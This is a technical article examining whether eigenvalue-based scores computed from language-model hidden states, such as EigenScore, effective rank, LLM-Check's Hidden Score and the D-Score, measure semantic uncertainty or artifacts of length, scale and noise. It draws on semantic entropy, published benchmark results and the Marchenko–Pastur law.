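# Telling semantic uncertainty from spectral artifacts in the hidden states of language models

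## Why would the eigenvalues of hidden states say anything about uncertainty?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It writes false sentences as fluently as true ones, so researchers look for a score they can compute alongside an answer that rises when the answer is unreliable. For one family of scores, they build a matrix from vectors inside the model and condense its eigenvalues into a single number. The reasoning is that eigenvalues measure how far the vectors spread out, and that this spread reflects doubt. Some evidence supports this, but eigenvalues also change with the number of vectors, their dimension, their size and other things unrelated to what an answer means, and it is often unclear what a given score measures.

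### Hidden states and their spectrum

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At every layer, each token has a hidden state, a vector of d numbers, where d is usually in the thousands. *LLM-Check* (Sriramanan, Bharti and colleagues) describes each layer as adding two updates to the hidden state. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other from a small feedforward network, which works on each token separately. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the hidden state into a probability for every possible next token. Because attention draws on earlier tokens, the hidden state of a sentence's last token can reflect the entire sentence, and researchers often use it as a summary of the sentence's meaning.

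If n hidden states are the rows of a matrix H, their Gram matrix HHᵀ contains the inner product of every pair, which is large when two vectors point the same way. The eigenvalues of this matrix, called its spectrum, measure the vectors' squared length along each of a set of perpendicular directions. They are never negative, and they add up to the total squared length. Subtracting the average vector from every row first makes each eigenvalue n times the variance along its direction, and the nonzero eigenvalues are then n times those of the covariance matrix.

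Suppose a model answers a question three times, and each answer gives a vector of length 1. If the answers agree, the vectors nearly coincide. If every pair has an inner product of 0.9, for example, the matrix of inner products has eigenvalues 2.8, 0.1 and 0.1. If the answers have little in common and every pair has an inner product of 0.1, the eigenvalues are 1.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The eigenvalues sum to 3 in both cases, but when the answers agree, nearly all of that sum lies in one direction instead of being spread almost evenly over three. Spectral scores turn this difference into a number in different ways. For instance, EigenScore averages the logarithms of the eigenvalues, while effective rank converts them into a count of directions.

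### Uncertainty over meanings

Semantic uncertainty is the spread of a model's answers to one prompt across meanings rather than wordings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, illustrate it with the question "What is the capital of France?" Suppose a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1. The entropy of that distribution, the usual measure of spread, is 0.94. It would be the same if the second answer were "Rome". Counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as one answer with probability 0.9 lowers the entropy to 0.33, which better reflects how little uncertainty there is about the answer.

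*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the opposite case. Asked for the target of the drug Sotorasib, a model sometimes answers KRAS G12C, which is right, and sometimes KRAS G12D, which is wrong, when only the random seed changes. The two answers differ by a single letter but have different meanings. Together, the two cases show that distance between strings is a poor guide to distance between meanings.

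Semantic entropy, the measure that these two papers develop, is the reference idea for everything that follows. It has three steps.

1. Sample several answers to the same prompt (ten, in the main experiments of Farquhar and colleagues).
2. Put two answers in the same cluster if each entails the other, given the question. A second language model judges entailment.
3. Add up the probabilities p(c) of the answers in each cluster c, and compute the entropy over clusters, −Σ p(c) log p(c). A simpler variant uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster as p(c).

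Researchers mostly judge such a score by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790 over 30 combinations of task and model, compared with 0.691 for entropy that ignores meaning.

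The clustering step is good but not perfect. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 generations by hand and found that their entailment classifier was right 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, the method put "1998" and "1 October 1998" in separate clusters and so indicated uncertainty where there was probably none.

### Two matrices

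Spectral methods are meant to work without the entailment model. If answers with similar meanings already have hidden states that are close together, a researcher can skip the clustering and measure the spread of the vectors directly. Researchers use two quite different matrices to measure this spread.

One matrix has a row and a column for each of K sampled answers. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced EigenScore in *INSIDE*. They sampled ten answers per question and took the hidden state of each answer's last token at a middle layer. They argue, as in the three-vector example, that when the answers share a meaning, their vectors are highly correlated and most eigenvalues are close to zero, and that when the answers diverge, more of the eigenvalues become substantial.

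Their appendix prints real spectra from LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta. Asked where the body best absorbs iron, the model gave answers that included the liver, the small intestine and fatty tissue. Seven of the ten eigenvalues were clearly above zero, and the score was −1.40. Asked which German princes chose the Holy Roman Emperor, it answered "electors" every time and scored −2.63, the value that a single large eigenvalue produces. (One eigenvalue stays large even with identical answers because Chen and colleagues do not subtract the average answer. They subtract from each vector the average of its own coordinates.)

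The argument leaves out the effect of wording on these spectra. In the printed cases, the number of eigenvalues above the floor of 0.001, a constant that the method adds to every eigenvalue, equals the number of distinct strings among the answers. Repeating an answer adds no eigenvalue above the floor, because the same prompt followed by the same words gives the same hidden state, but any change of wording gives a new vector. When the model answered one question with a mixture of "substitute" and "a substitute", a second eigenvalue of 0.18 appeared and the score rose from −2.63 to −2.40, although the meaning was the same. The rise was small, and the answer still counted as confident under the paper's threshold of −1.74.

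The other matrix has a row and a column for each of the T tokens of a single answer. Medina, Isufaj and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Local and Global Entropy for Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs*, build it from the tokens that the model generates; Sriramanan and colleagues also include the prompt's tokens. This method takes much less computation because it needs no repeated sampling, but it needs a different justification because there are no alternative answers to compare. Medina and colleagues propose that hidden states stay within a narrow set of directions when a model retrieves a fact it has encoded well, and spread across more directions when it is piecing together something plausible. That may be true, but it is a further hypothesis about how models work, and hidden states might well spread out in the same way when a sentence covers several topics.

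The two matrices also differ in how their sizes are set. The researcher chooses K and can keep it the same for every question. T is the number of tokens in the answer, typically tens to hundreds, so it varies between answers. An entropy computed from the spectrum of a T by T matrix can be as high as log T, so longer answers can reach higher scores. Medina and colleagues therefore divide by a function of log T.

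### Uncertain, wrong and hallucinated

Papers on this subject often call their scores hallucination detectors and test how well they predict whether answers are correct. Uncertainty, error and hallucination overlap, but they differ in ways that matter for any score based on spread.

Semantic uncertainty is a property of a model and a prompt, so it can be defined without an answer key, whereas correctness depends on whether a particular answer matches the facts. For example, a model asked to name any prime number may give answers with many different meanings and be right every time. Hallucination is the loosest of these terms. Farquhar and colleagues point out that it has come to cover a vast array of failures, and they limit their claims to confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that a different random seed would have changed them. They exclude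 errors that a model makes consistently because it learned them from its training data.

No measure of spread can detect those consistent errors. In an example from Chen and colleagues, LLaMA-7B was asked who has won the most Stanley Cups and answered "the detroit red wings" every time (it is the Montreal Canadiens). The score was −2.63, the same as for a different question that the model answered correctly and just as unanimously with "electors".

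*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well semantic entropy detects errors that a model repeats across samples. It called an error self-consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same wrong meaning. Across four models and two sets of questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 when all the wrong answers in the test were self-consistent, and 0.82 to 0.92 when none were. Values below 0.5 are expected because self-consistent errors have no spread in meaning by definition, while correct answers usually have a little. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors than small models, but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more.

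The problem may be worse for models that reason at length before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off without changing the weights. With reasoning on, the chance that two wrong answers to a problem coincide rose in all ten comparisons, such as from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on one set of competition mathematics problems. Reasoning also reduced the number of errors, so there were fewer to miss. The experiment examined final answers, not hidden states, but a spectral score over K answers starts from the same samples.

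Hidden states do still contain information about correctness. Tan and colleagues also trained classifiers on the hidden state of the last token, using answers labelled right or wrong, and these scored 0.69 to 0.86 even on self-consistent errors. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that such classifiers scored 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models on questions that invite common misconceptions. In their data, right and wrong answers differed mainly in the average position of their hidden states, and hardly in the shape of the spread around that average.

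Applying the same rotation to every vector in a set leaves their inner products unchanged, and so leaves the eigenvalues unchanged too. The eigenvalues therefore depend on how the vectors lie relative to one another, not on which region of the space they occupy. If correctness depends mostly on region, a trained classifier can detect it but an eigenvalue score cannot. An eigenvalue score could plausibly measure semantic uncertainty, and through it detect the errors that come with disagreement.

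### What a score has to show

AUROC alone cannot settle whether the eigenvalues reflect uncertainty, because it depends only on the labels and the order of the scores. Anything that tends to be larger for wrong answers will produce a good AUROC, whatever it measures. The eleven questions in Chen and colleagues' appendix illustrate the calculation. By their labels, the model got four right and seven wrong, which makes 28 pairs of a wrong answer with a right one. The wrong answer has the higher EigenScore in 24 pairs, and one pair is tied (Red Wings and electors). Counting the tie as half gives an AUROC of 24.5/28, or 0.875. On four full question sets, the same model's AUROC ranged from 0.765 to 0.827. The labels can be debatable: "in the small intestine" counted as wrong because the reference answer was the duodenum, which is the first part of the small intestine.

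Eigenvalues can also vary with things other than meaning, such as answer length. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a re-evaluation of several detectors, reports that wrong answers tended to be longer, and that EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 for one model and 0.89 for another. Vector size can matter too, since doubling every hidden state makes every eigenvalue four times as large, which raises their average logarithm by log 4 without changing what the answers mean. Anisotropy, the tendency of hidden states to share a few dominant directions, can give even unrelated answers one large eigenvalue in common.

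We can test whether the eigenvalues reflect semantic uncertainty by holding fixed the number, dimension and size of the vectors, the direction they share, and the length of the answers. The score should still change when the meanings change, and stay the same when only the wording does.

Two more of the printed cases show what a failure of EigenScore would look like. Asked when Mass in Latin ended, LLaMA-7B gave 1969 in nine of ten answers, variously phrased, and 1965 in the other. Asked who said "I will not go quietly into the night", it named five different people. Grouping the printed answers by hand gives a semantic entropy of about 0.3 for the Mass and 1.5 for the quotation. The EigenScores are −1.59 and −1.61, which rank the near-unanimous answers as very slightly more uncertain. Two questions are too few to generalize from, and length may account for much of the result, because one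 of the answers about the Mass is a full sentence while most of the others are just a date. Comparing answers of equal length would test this.

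## How are the main spectral scores computed?

The main spectral scores differ in which vectors they use and how they summarize the spectrum. EigenScore and effective rank use one hidden state from each of several sampled answers, while LLM-Check's Hidden Score and the D-Score use the hidden states of all the tokens in a single text. EigenScore and the Hidden Score average the logarithms of the eigenvalues, while effective rank and the D-Score count directions. Only the averages change with the length of the vectors.

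### Scores over several answers

EigenScore starts from the last-token, middle-layer hidden states of K = 10 answers, which Chen and colleagues sample at temperature 0.5. (Temperature controls how often the model departs from its most probable next token.) If the columns of Z are these vectors, each with the average of its own coordinates subtracted, the score is

E = (1/K) log det(ZᵀZ + αI),

with α = 0.001. This equals the average log eigenvalue, because a determinant is the product of the eigenvalues. Without α, a single repeated answer would make one eigenvalue zero and the score minus infinity.

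Olivier Roy and Martin Vetterli introduced effective rank in signal processing in 2007. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, apply it to the hidden states of ten answers sampled at temperature 1.0, again using the last token at the middle layer. They compute the singular values σᵢ of the matrix of hidden states, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of its Gram matrix. They divide each singular value by the sum of them all to get shares pᵢ, and the score is the exponential of the shares' entropy, exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). The score equals 1 if all the vectors point the same way, and it equals the number of vectors if they are orthogonal and equally long. It needs no α, because a singular value of zero adds nothing to the entropy.

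The table shows how the two scores behave in some simple cases. It uses ten vectors of length 1 and natural logarithms, and represents unrelated answers as orthogonal vectors.

| Ten sampled answers | Semantic entropy | EigenScore, α = 0.001 | EigenScore, α = 0.000001 | EigenScore, α = 0.001, vectors twice as long | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten unrelated answers | 2.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.39 | 10 |
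| Ten wordings of one answer, cosine similarity 0.9 | 0 | −1.84 | −1.85 | −0.46 | 5.8 |
| Two unrelated answers, five times each | 0.69 | −5.20 | −10.73 | −4.93 | 2 |
| Two unrelated answers, nine times and once | 0.33 | −5.31 | −10.83 | −5.03 | 1.8 |
| One answer, ten times | 0 | −5.99 | −12.20 | −5.85 | 1 |

The constant α sets the bottom of the EigenScore scale. With α = 0.001, ten identical answers give nine eigenvalues equal to α and a score of (ln 10 + 9 ln 0.001)/10, or −5.99. Lowering α to 0.000001 reduces that score to −12.20 but leaves the score for ten unrelated answers at zero. It also doubles the weight of each new direction, so an eigenvalue that rises from α to 1 adds 1.38 to the score instead of 0.69.

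As a result, EigenScore depends much more on the number of distinct directions than on how often each answer occurs. When one of ten otherwise identical answers differs, EigenScore rises by 0.68. When five of the ten give that different answer, it rises by only another 0.10. The same two changes raise semantic entropy by 0.33 and then by 0.37.

The row with ten wordings shows a more serious problem. These answers share one meaning, so their semantic entropy is zero, but both spectral scores rate them as much more uncertain than an even split between two unrelated answers. Even at a cosine similarity of 0.99, EigenScore is −3.83 and effective rank is 2.8, still above their values for the even split. This happens because ten different wordings occupy ten directions, and both the logarithm and the square root magnify small eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues interpret effective rank as the effective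 number of semantic categories, which requires answers with the same meaning to have parallel vectors and answers with different meanings to have orthogonal ones. Using shares of the eigenvalues themselves, as density-matrix scores do, would lower the count for the ten wordings from 5.8 to 1.6.

Vector length affects only EigenScore. Multiplying every vector by s adds 2 ln s to the score when α is negligible. Otherwise, the effect depends on the answers. Doubling the vectors adds 1.39 for ten unrelated answers but only 0.14 for ten identical ones, because nine of their eigenvalues stay at α. Multiplying the vectors by s is equivalent to dividing α by s² and then adding 2 ln s to the score. An α of 0.001 is therefore a relatively higher floor for a model with short hidden states than for one with long hidden states.

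Chen and colleagues' formula omits two details that can be inferred from the spectra they print. First, their score of −2.63 for ten identical answers uses a base-10 logarithm; the natural logarithm would give −6.05. The base does not affect AUROC. Second, their code probably divides the Gram matrix by d, the hidden-state dimension. The largest eigenvalue for the ten identical answers is 5.23, which implies a squared length of about 0.52 per answer, and that would be very short for a raw hidden state of 4,096 numbers.

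This division matters because it shrinks the eigenvalues but not α. Suppose someone scaled ten hidden states to length 1, divided the Gram matrix by 4,096 and kept α at 0.001. A set of ten identical answers would then score −6.78 and a set of ten unrelated answers −6.69, so the score would lose almost all of its range.

### Is EigenScore an entropy?

Chen and colleagues justify their score by saying that it represents the differential entropy of the answers in embedding space. Differential entropy extends entropy to continuous quantities. For a d-dimensional Gaussian with covariance C, it is ½ ln det C + (d/2) ln(2πe).

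The claim fails as stated because C is a d by d matrix, while EigenScore uses a K by K matrix. Ten answers span at most ten of the 4,096 directions in LLaMA-7B's hidden space. They have no variance in the other directions, so the determinant of their covariance matrix is zero and the entropy is minus infinity.

Adding α rescues the claim in a modified form. The d by d matrix ZZᵀ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as ZᵀZ, plus d − K further zeros. Adding α to every eigenvalue of both matrices therefore gives

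det(αI_d + ZZᵀ) = α^(d−K) det(αI_K + ZᵀZ).

The left side is the determinant for a Gaussian with covariance αI + ZZᵀ, which has extra variance α in every direction (a "ridge"). With E in natural logarithms, the entropy of this Gaussian is

h = (K/2) E + ((d − K)/2) ln α + (d/2) ln(2πe).

Only the first term depends on the answers, so EigenScore ranks questions exactly as the entropy of this Gaussian does, as long as K, d and α stay the same. The constants mostly determine the entropy's value. With d = 4,096 and α = 0.001, the entropy is about −8,301 for ten orthogonal unit vectors and only 30 lower for ten identical ones.

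This Gaussian may not describe the answers well. A covariance measures spread around an average, but EigenScore does not subtract the average answer. Adding the same vector to every answer therefore generally changes EigenScore, even though shifting a Gaussian does not change its entropy. This matters when all hidden states share a direction.

Sampled answers are also unlikely to follow a Gaussian, since they tend to cluster. The Gaussian has the highest entropy of any distribution with a given covariance, so the formula gives an upper limit, and the entropy of clustered answers may be far below it. The entropy argument confirms that EigenScore measures geometric spread, but it gives no reason to think that this spread reflects differences in meaning.

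### What the original experiments found

Chen and colleagues tested EigenScore on four question sets. CoQA and SQuAD supply a passage containing the answer, while Natural Questions (NQ) and TriviaQA require the model to answer from memory. The researchers counted an answer as correct if its sentence embedding, computed by a separate model, had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the reference answer's. The table gives the AUROC range across three models (LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and OPT-6.7B). Lexical similarity measures how much the wording of the sampled answers overlaps, and perplexity uses the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of its answer.

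| Questions | EigenScore | Lexical similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.765–0.804 | 0.712–0.748 | 0.609–0.641 |
| SQuAD | 0.815–0.838 | 0.728–0.774 | 0.575–0.591 |
| NQ | 0.765–0.782 | 0.715–0.749 | 0.735–0.764 |
| TriviaQA | 0.803–0.830 | 0.782–0.829 | 0.826–0.847 |

EigenScore did best on the first three datasets, although part of its lead (about one point on CoQA) came from clipping extreme activations. On TriviaQA, where most answers are one or two words, perplexity did slightly better.

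The results depend on how the experimenters define a correct answer. Chen and colleagues also used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that an answer shares, in order, with the reference. With LLaMA-7B on CoQA, raising the ROUGE-L threshold for a correct answer from 0.3 to 0.7 raised EigenScore's AUROC from 0.764 to 0.835. Sriramanan and colleagues object to labeling answers this way because several hallucinated words can leave an answer's ROUGE-L score almost unchanged.

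In an appendix, Chen and colleagues report 0.712 for EigenScore and 0.649 for semantic entropy, with LLaMA-7B on CoQA. They took the semantic entropy figure from another paper and followed that paper's set-up for the comparison. In their main experiment, with the same model and questions, EigenScore reached 0.804. The change of set-up, which included using five samples instead of ten, therefore lowered EigenScore's result by more than the gap between the two methods, which makes the comparison less clear.

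Wang and colleagues ran all the methods themselves on TriviaQA, SQuAD, NQ and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. They counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. The methods' AUROCs, averaged over the four datasets, were very close.

| Model | Effective rank | EigenScore | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.759 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.755 | 0.752 | 0.750 |
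| Mistral-7B | 0.777 | 0.771 | 0.774 |

Effective rank had the highest score in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, and Wang and colleagues say it has an overall advantage. We would call it a tie with EigenScore, because the largest average difference between the two is about 0.006, and other results in the paper vary by more than that for no obvious reason. With Llama-2-13B on TriviaQA, for example, effective rank scored 0.741 with 10 answers, 0.776 with 15 and 0.744 with 20, and EigenScore rose and fell in the same way.

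Sampling temperature had a much larger effect than the choice of score. For Mistral-7B, the best version of effective rank averaged 0.777 at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.0, but 0.677 at 0.1 and 0.644 at 2.0. At 0.1 it did worse than asking the model whether its answer was false, which scored 0.703. Performance probably drops at the extremes because nearly all the samples are the same at very low temperatures, and at very high ones they differ even when the model can answer correctly.

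### Scores over the tokens of one text

Wang and colleagues also tried a version that needs only one answer. They computed the effective rank of the hidden states in every three consecutive layers and averaged the results. The average was about 1.9 for almost every answer, and its AUROC was only about 0.57. LLM-Check and the D-Score get more vectors from a single text by using all of its tokens.

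Sriramanan and colleagues put the hidden states of all T tokens, from both the prompt and the answer, into a d by T matrix H. Their Hidden Score is the mean log eigenvalue of HᵀH, or (2/T) Σ ln σᵢ, where σᵢ are the singular values of H. *CLAWS* (2025) omits the factor of 2, which doesn't change the ranking. The score is close to EigenScore with tokens in place of answers, but its formula has no centring and no α.

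If we build the matrix one token at a time, each new vector multiplies the determinant by its squared distance from the span of the earlier vectors. The Hidden Score is therefore the average log of this squared distance over all tokens. It is high when hidden states keep adding components that are not linear combinations of the earlier ones.

Sriramanan and colleagues divide by T to remove the explicit dependence on sequence length. This cancels the growth in the number of terms, but each term still depends on the token's position, because the span of the earlier tokens keeps growing and leaves fewer dimensions outside it. When there are more tokens than dimensions, the determinant is zero and the score is minus infinity. Vector length also has its full effect on the score, because no α limits it.

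*D-Score* (Raimondi, Evangelista and colleagues, 2026) replaces the average with a count. The D-Score is the number of singular values that satisfy σ₁/σᵢ ≤ τ, where σ₁ is the largest singular value and τ is a tolerance greater than 1. For example, if the singular values are 10, 6, 3 and 1 and τ is 4, the D-Score is 3. (The paper's introduction reverses the inequality; the version here follows its formal definition.) Rescaling the hidden states does not change the count, but the count can be as high as T, so longer texts can reach higher scores.

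Raimondi and colleagues base the D-Score on the hypothesis that when a text contradicts something the model has encoded, the hidden states carry traces of both the claim and the counter-evidence. They prove that if such a conflict adds q sufficiently strong directions, all orthogonal to the existing ones, the D-Score rises by at least q. The proof is correct, but it also applies to any other content that adds q such directions. They acknowledge that long, diverse or complex texts could produce the same pattern.

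They compared the two scores on FAVA-Annotation, a set of model outputs in which people marked factual errors, and on the summaries in RAGTruth, where people marked statements the source document did not support. They counted a text as hallucinated if it contained at least one marked error. The AUROCs were as follows.

| Model | FAVA: Hidden Score | FAVA: D-Score | RAGTruth: Hidden Score | RAGTruth: D-Score |
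|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.584 | 0.629 | 0.541 | 0.573 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.571 | 0.670 | 0.550 | 0.615 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.582 | 0.639 | 0.519 | 0.602 |

The D-Score did better in all six comparisons, but both scores were fairly weak detectors. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Raimondi and colleagues report the best layer for each model instead of choosing the layer on separate data, though many nearby combinations of layer and τ gave similar results for Llama-3-8B on FAVA. We have some doubts about the simpler baselines in the FAVA comparison, because perplexity and two entropy scores have exactly the same AUROCs for Llama-2-7B as for Llama-3-8B, which is very unlikely for two different models.

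A further experiment bears on the conflict hypothesis. If the D-Score responds to errors that the model can recognise, it should do better when the test includes only those errors. Raimondi and colleagues asked each model whether each text was hallucinated, and removed the hallucinated texts that it failed to flag. The D-Score's AUROC rose from 0.670 to 0.725 for Llama-3-8B, with 118 texts remaining, but rose by less than 0.02 for Vicuna-7B and did not rise for Llama-2-7B. The support for the hypothesis therefore comes mainly from one model.

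The style of the answer can matter too. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) tested LLM-Check and other detectors on answers that included step-by-step reasoning. The more advanced detectors lost their usual advantage over perplexity.

### Different versions of EigenScore

Later papers often use EigenScore as a baseline but do not always compute the same quantity. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reimplemented it for a benchmark of 16 detectors, and *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) used another version. Both versions and the original set α to 0.001.

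| Version | Hidden state | Samples | Matrix | Final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Last token, middle layer | 10, temperature 0.5 | Gram matrix, each vector minus its own coordinate average | Mean of logs |
| Li and colleagues | Average over answer tokens, last layer | 5, temperature 1.0 | Covariance across samples | Mean of base-10 logs |
| Aiersilan | Last token, last layer | 10, temperature 0.7 | Gram matrix after subtracting the average answer, divided by d | Sum of logs |

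Some of these differences, such as taking a sum instead of a mean or changing the base of the logarithm, rescale every score without changing the ranking. The choice of matrix can change the ranking. For example, subtracting the average answer from ten identical answers removes the large eigenvalue, leaving all ten eigenvalues at the floor.

The evidence on which hidden state to use is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that the final layers did significantly worse than the middle ones, and that the last token did better than an average over tokens. Li and colleagues used the options that did worse in that comparison, averaging final-layer states over tokens. But Wang and colleagues found almost no difference in effective rank's performance between the last and middle layers of Llama-2-7B (averages of 0.763 and 0.764).

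EigenScore did much worse in OpenHalDet than in the original paper. Averaged over eight sets of questions, its AUROC was between 0.594 and 0.645 for four Llama and Qwen models, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were correct. Semantic entropy, which does not use hidden states, scored between 0.587 and 0.660 on the same questions, so much of the drop probably comes from something that affects both methods rather than from the reimplementation of EigenScore. Possible causes include the smaller number of samples, the newer models and the mix of questions, some of which were multiple choice.

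Another rerun of EigenScore, in *HIDE and Seek* (2025), also gave lower AUROCs than the original results. With a Llama 3 model, EigenScore reached 0.653 on SQuAD, 0.683 on NQ and 0.761 on TriviaQA. The drop is largest on SQuAD, where EigenScore originally had its clearest lead.

Aiersilan's AUROCs for EigenScore were close to chance, between 0.433 and 0.529 over 12 combinations of model and dataset, but they are very little evidence about the formula. The benchmark supplied a right and a wrong answer to each prompt, and the detector had to tell them apart. EigenScore is computed only from new answers sampled from the prompt, so the right and wrong answers receive the same score, apart from random variation in the samples. Aiersilan gives the same explanation and does not treat the result as a limitation of the method.

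## What spectrum does pure noise produce, and how does it change with sample size and dimension?

The spectrum of random vectors can be far from flat even when they favour no direction. A researcher who sees structure in the eigenvalues of hidden states therefore needs to know what spectrum the same number of random vectors of the same dimension would produce. This can be calculated precisely with random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices. For the simplest kind of noise, the shape of the spectrum depends only on the aspect ratio γ = d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of vectors.

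### The Marchenko–Pastur law

Suppose every coordinate of n hidden states is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The true covariance matrix, which an unlimited supply of such vectors would reveal, is then the identity, and every true eigenvalue is 1. The sample covariance matrix is HᵀH/n, where the rows of H are the n hidden states, and its eigenvalues are not all 1. Vladimir Marchenko and Leonid Pastur showed in 1967 that when n and d are both large, the nonzero eigenvalues fill the interval from a = (1 − √γ)² to b = (1 + √γ)², with density

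f(x) = √((b − x)(x − a)) / (2πγx).

If the noise has variance σ² instead of 1, both edges are σ² times as large. If there are more dimensions than vectors, the remaining d − n eigenvalues are exactly zero.

The law assumes independent coordinates with the same mean and variance, but they need not be Gaussian. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, also require a finite fourth moment, which rules out very heavy tails and ensures that no eigenvalue lands outside the interval. The law is exact only in the limit, but it is usually a good approximation with a hundred or so vectors.

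The table applies the law to d = 4,096, as in LLaMA-7B. The third column gives the eigenvalues of the Gram matrix divided by d, which are the covariance eigenvalues divided by γ. The last two columns summarize that Gram matrix.

| Vectors n | Nonzero covariance eigenvalues | Eigenvalues of HHᵀ/d | Participation ratio | Mean log eigenvalue of HHᵀ/d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 370–451 | 0.90–1.10 | 10 | −0.001 |
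| 100 | 29–55 | 0.71–1.34 | 98 | −0.01 |
| 400 | 4.8–17.6 | 0.47–1.72 | 364 | −0.05 |
| 1,000 | 1.05–9.1 | 0.26–2.23 | 804 | −0.13 |
| 4,096 | 0–4 | 0–4 | 2,048 | −1 |

The true eigenvalues are 1 in every row, and only n changes. Even so, the smallest nonzero covariance eigenvalue at 100 tokens is larger than the largest one at 400. Most of this shift occurs because the sample eigenvalues add up to about d, as the true ones do, but only n of them are nonzero, so those n average about d/n. Dividing the Gram matrix by d removes this effect and keeps the average at 1. The spread around the average remains and grows with n. The covariance eigenvalues do eventually approach 1 as more vectors are added, but slowly. With 40,960 vectors, ten for every dimension, they still range from 0.47 to 1.73.

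The Hidden Score of Sriramanan and colleagues is the mean log eigenvalue of the undivided Gram matrix, so on this noise it equals the last column plus ln d, a constant for a given model. It falls by only 0.04 between 100 and 400 tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens corrects well for length with this kind of noise. The D-Score depends much more on length. It counts the singular values within a factor τ of the largest. The largest singular value of the noise is only 1.37 times the smallest at 100 tokens and 1.91 times at 400, so with any τ above 1.91, the D-Score equals the number of tokens.

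### Ten answers

Ten sampled answers in 4,096 dimensions are an extreme case, with γ = 409.6. Two independent random vectors of this dimension are almost orthogonal, because their cosine similarity averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d, or 0.016. The ten Gram eigenvalues therefore all lie between about 0.90 and 1.10. The effective rank is 9.997 out of a possible 10, and EigenScore, with the same scaling, is close to 0. Ten completely unrelated answers would give the same values, so neither score distinguishes noise from the greatest possible disagreement.

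In this case, a spectrum can therefore easily differ from the noise spectrum, and the difference means little. If every pair of answers had a cosine similarity of just 0.05, the largest eigenvalue would be 1.45, well above the noise. Answers to the same question share a prompt and usually a topic, so their hidden states will almost always be more similar than that.

Noise matters more when it is added to a real signal. Suppose each answer's vector is the sum of a part that depends on its meaning and an independent random part that depends on its wording. In 4,096 dimensions, the random parts are nearly orthogonal to one another and to the meaning parts, so they raise each eigenvalue by roughly the squared length of one random part. Wording noise therefore acts like a larger α in EigenScore. The table shows the effect on ten vectors of length 1, with α = 0.001 and natural logarithms.

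| Ten answers | Noise share of squared length | EigenScore | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| One meaning | 0 | −5.99 | 1 |
| Two unrelated meanings, five times each | 0 | −5.20 | 2 |
| One meaning | 10% | −1.84 | 5.8 |
| Two unrelated meanings, five times each | 10% | −1.53 | 6.5 |
| One meaning | 20% | −1.23 | 7.1 |

Without noise, going from one meaning to two raises EigenScore by 0.79. With 10% noise, the same change raises it by only 0.31, about half as much as doubling the noise does. Effective rank behaves similarly. On both measures, one meaning with 20% noise scores higher than two meanings with 10%. These numbers are only illustrative, because differences in wording are unlikely to be spread evenly over all dimensions in practice.

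### When does a real direction stand out?

Now suppose that one direction has true variance 1 + θ, with θ > 0, while every other direction still has variance 1. Statisticians call such a direction a spike. It might, for example, separate hidden states about one subject from those about another. A spike produces a sample eigenvalue above the noise only if θ is large enough.

Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, found where the change happens. The largest sample eigenvalue separates from the noise only if θ is greater than √γ. (Their own γ² is n/d, the inverse of the γ used here.) They proved this for complex Gaussian data with at least as many samples as dimensions, and conjectured that the same threshold holds for real data. Hidden states consist of real numbers, and a text usually has fewer tokens than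 the model has dimensions, so the theorem that applies to them is the later one by Baik and Silverstein. It covers real and complex data, Gaussian or not, and any ratio of dimensions to samples. Above the threshold, the spike's sample eigenvalue is close to

λ = (1 + θ)(1 + γ/θ),

which is always larger than the true value of 1 + θ.

Baik and Silverstein checked the formula with simulations. In one, they took 1,000 samples in 2,000 dimensions and gave two directions true variances of 4 and 3. The formula predicts sample eigenvalues of 6.67 and 6.00. They obtained 6.40 and 5.85 with Gaussian data, and 6.73 and 6.01 with data that took only the values −1 and 1. They gave a third direction a small variance of 0.1, which in theory should not produce a separate sample eigenvalue when there are more dimensions than samples.

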